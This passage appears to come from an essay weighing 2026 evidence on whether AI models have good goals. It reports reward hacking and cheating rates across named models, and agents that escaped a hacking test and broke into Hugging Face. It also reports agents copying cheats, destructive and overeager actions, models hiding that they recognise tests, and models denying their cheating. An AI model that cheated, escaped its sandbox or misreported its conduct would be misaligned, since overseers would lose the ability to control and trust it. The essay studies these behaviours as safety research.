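| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The worst model in the table cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. All of them were pretrained on vast amounts of human writing, so that alone can't explain the difference. Much of it probably comes from later training, and from how carefully each company checked that its models earned their rewards without cheating. This is good news for people who hope to control what models do, but it weakens the case that human writing alone will make AIs behave decently.

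Even at the lowest rate, 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks like these, if the tasks were independent.

This kind of cheating mainly suggests goals tied to the training signal. The clearest example came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) says the agents were looking for the answers to the test. But METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its August 2026 investigation that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. People cheat in exams too, but few students would break into another institution to find out how their exam is marked.

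*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) complicates this explanation. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid studied how cheating spreads when agents can see one another's work. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated without having seen another agent cheat. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Of those who had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those who had seen no teammates' work on the first.

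Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". An agent that wanted only to get its work accepted should lose interest in a cheat that had failed, so this looks more like imitation than a determined pursuit of high marks. One possible source of the imitation is human conformity. Another is pretraining, in which the model learned to continue whatever text it was given, because a record full of cheating is usually followed by more cheating.

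Complaints from users give a broader but less reliable picture. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI sorted into overlapping categories. The largest named category, at 43.4%, was overeagerness, and 17.2% of the reports involved destructive actions. Only 6% involved cheating to get a reward. Overeagerness could come from a human-like wish to be useful or from training that rewarded finishing tasks. None of the named categories resembles a love of squiggles, but another 43.1% of reports went into "other misalignment", which could contain almost anything. Nobody has verified the incidents, and users are unlikely to report a hidden goal that never interferes with their work.

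### Has a model already understood goodness?

*Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), a written conversation between the AI safety researcher known as davidad and a critic named Gabriel, offers a more hopeful explanation of recent models. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would arrive at because the world makes it useful. Davidad compares goodness to the integral in mathematics. Calculating integrals takes many seemingly unrelated tricks, but we would expect aliens to have mostly the same ones.

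Davidad thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models went from echoing human values to grasping goodness itself. The game-playing program AlphaZero had earlier led him to doubt that intelligence brings morality, because it planned so well without any. He still thinks intelligence is possible without morality. But he now believes the most efficient way to build a capable planner is to have it learn nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and find more coherent versions of them. He thinks this makes alignment much easier, though not automatic.

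Gabriel thinks that neither humans nor models have found any such concept. He says that if goodness were like the integral, we would have solved whole classes of moral problems by now, such as what to do about abortion and prisons, how to bring up children well and how to stop democracies from failing in predictable ways. Davidad replies that people could work out the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral. He also thinks science is badly suited to ethics, because it relies on repeatable conditions and an outside observer.

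Gabriel also objects that models regularly lie to him and give contradictory moral answers depending on the question's wording. Davidad agrees that they often try to deceive people. He attributes this to instructions that treat the model as an opponent and to reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which he says rewarded a cheating personality. He says a student who understands calculus can still make mistakes in an exam, but those mistakes follow a different pattern and the student improves with practice.

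That may be true, but it makes his theory hard to test. If kind behaviour shows that a model understands goodness, and deception only shows that its coding rewards were bad, no behaviour could count against the theory. Barnett and his colleagues made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Davidad does make one testable prediction, that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will largely dissolve by 2032.

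Davidad's evidence is also difficult for anyone else to check. He doesn't think question-and-answer tests can measure a model's grasp of goodness, so he relies on what people with more than 1,000 hours of experience notice when talking to models. Gabriel worries that someone who talks to a model all day will gradually adopt its associations and tastes, and that its answers will suit their personality. Davidad admits that he would have avoided language models if he had cared only about keeping his own judgment sound.

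A commenter suggested an easier test. If a model has grasped goodness, its moral answers shouldn't depend on the language of the question. According to the commenter, when asked in Russian, early versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek sometimes repeated Russia's position on the war in Ukraine, and gave more moralistic answers about drug use. This suggests that those versions were repeating the dominant opinion in the language they were using, as Gabriel would expect. The same test on the models davidad admires would be more informative.

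Even if davidad is right about the concept, models could understand it without acting on it. Prime numbers are about as natural an abstraction as there could be, but only Pebblesorters want to build prime-sized heaps of pebbles. His case for welcoming more capable AI depends on models acting on what they understand. He expects them to do so increasingly as AIs improve themselves and human interference matters less. Gabriel calls it irresponsible to bet the future of humanity on a prediction so far from anything people have observed.

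### Two readings of the evidence

An optimist can point out that no experiment here has found a model with a goal anything like making squiggles. Betley's model behaved like a recognizable villain, GPT-4o's prejudices are ugly but not mysterious, and the agents in Vaid's experiments copied their colleagues. Training for good behaviour sometimes carries over to new situations, and some companies have reduced cheating to a few per cent or less. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thinks most current models are pretty well aligned. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he compared what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after ideal reflection, and said the choice was close but he would probably pick Claude.

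But he remains very worried about future models, and a pessimist can accept nearly all the same evidence. Gabriel thinks most individual humans would be terrible with a great deal of power, so models with human-like goals may still be unfit to rule. And if models pursue high marks for their own sake, they already have a goal their makers never intended.

A goal tied to the training signal could become arbitrary as the AI that has it grows more powerful. An AI that liked satisfying requests might invent trivial ones, and a coding model that valued passing tests might fill a galaxy with easy tests of its own. To an outsider this would look as pointless as making paperclips, although the goal began with something people rewarded. The absence of squiggles from today's experiments is therefore weaker evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares than it seems.

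The optimist's strongest evidence is that models seem to generalize through human ideas about character. This counts against the most extreme pessimist view, that training picks goals more or less at random, because the results would then be much harder to explain in human terms. But training also rewards things that no good character would do, which is the pessimist's strongest evidence. InternetUA reports that an August 2026 study by Anthropic connects the two, because models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

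### Why good behaviour can't settle it

Suppose we think it equally likely that a model cares about people or that it only wants high scores. Suppose also that a caring model would pass a certain kind of safety test 99% of the time, and a score-seeker 95% of the time. One pass raises the chance that the model cares only from 50% to 51%. If the tests are independent, 100 passes in a row raise it to about 98%. So repeated good behaviour can be strong evidence that a model cares about people, provided that a model with bad goals would sometimes behave differently.

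If the score-seeker recognizes the tests and passes them 99% of the time too, the chance that the model cares stays at 50% no matter how many tests it passes.

Models do sometimes recognize tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model can recognize a test without wanting to deceive the tester, just as an honest student knows when there is an exam. But because models can recognize tests, a low rate of cheating in them may not carry over to situations where the model thinks nobody is checking. People also can't always rely on a model's own account. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking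 tasks, most would not admit to cheating when asked.

A harder problem would remain even if no model could recognize a test. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed "dangerous inputs". Developers want to know how an AI would behave in these situations, but they can't safely test it there, so all of their direct evidence comes from safer ones. Similarly, a cashier who never steals under a camera may be honest, but that record doesn't show what the same person would do if they could empty the vault and escape.

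More testing in safe situations doesn't close this gap. If a model misbehaves in none of 3,000 independent trials, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below 0.1%. A rate just under that would still mean nearly 1,000 failures in a million similar decisions. The estimate also doesn't apply to decisions of a different kind, such as whether to obey people who can no longer switch the model off.

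A much more powerful system will probably also come from a different training run. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on Gray Swan's test, so one model's good behaviour doesn't reliably predict how others will behave, even when they come from the same company.

### What could help

A model can behave well without having good values, and the most direct way to check is to read its internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe in words the numbers inside the original, and another copy to reconstruct those numbers from the description alone. A close reconstruction shows that the description carried much of the information. The description could still be false, because the training never directly rewards truth, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They also tried the technique on a model that its makers had deliberately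 misaligned. AI investigators who could use the technique did better than those who couldn't, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

These exercises are valuable because somebody knows the right answer. If investigators reliably find goals that others have hidden, we should take it more seriously when they look inside an ordinary model and find nothing alarming. A skilled model might still hide its goals better than people hide the ones they plant. Lindsey thinks this work is becoming more urgent because models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models.

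Researchers could also try to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They could pretrain several small models on different collections of text, perhaps leaving out most stories about villains or about AIs, and then train them all identically as assistants. If Barnett is right, the models' goals should differ in ways that reflect the text they were pretrained on. If the goals depend almost entirely on the rewards used in later training, human writing offers much less protection than he hopes.

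Predicting a stronger model's behaviour from a weaker one would bear more directly on successors. A research group could study a weak model and record how it expects a stronger one with the same training to behave in unfamiliar situations before testing the stronger one. Chen and colleagues' fixes still worked when model size increased 4.7 times, which is a start. If a theory kept making correct predictions over much larger increases, especially about strange, previously unseen behaviour, people would have some reason to trust it about the next model, though it would still have to be right about the first AI that could realistically disobey.
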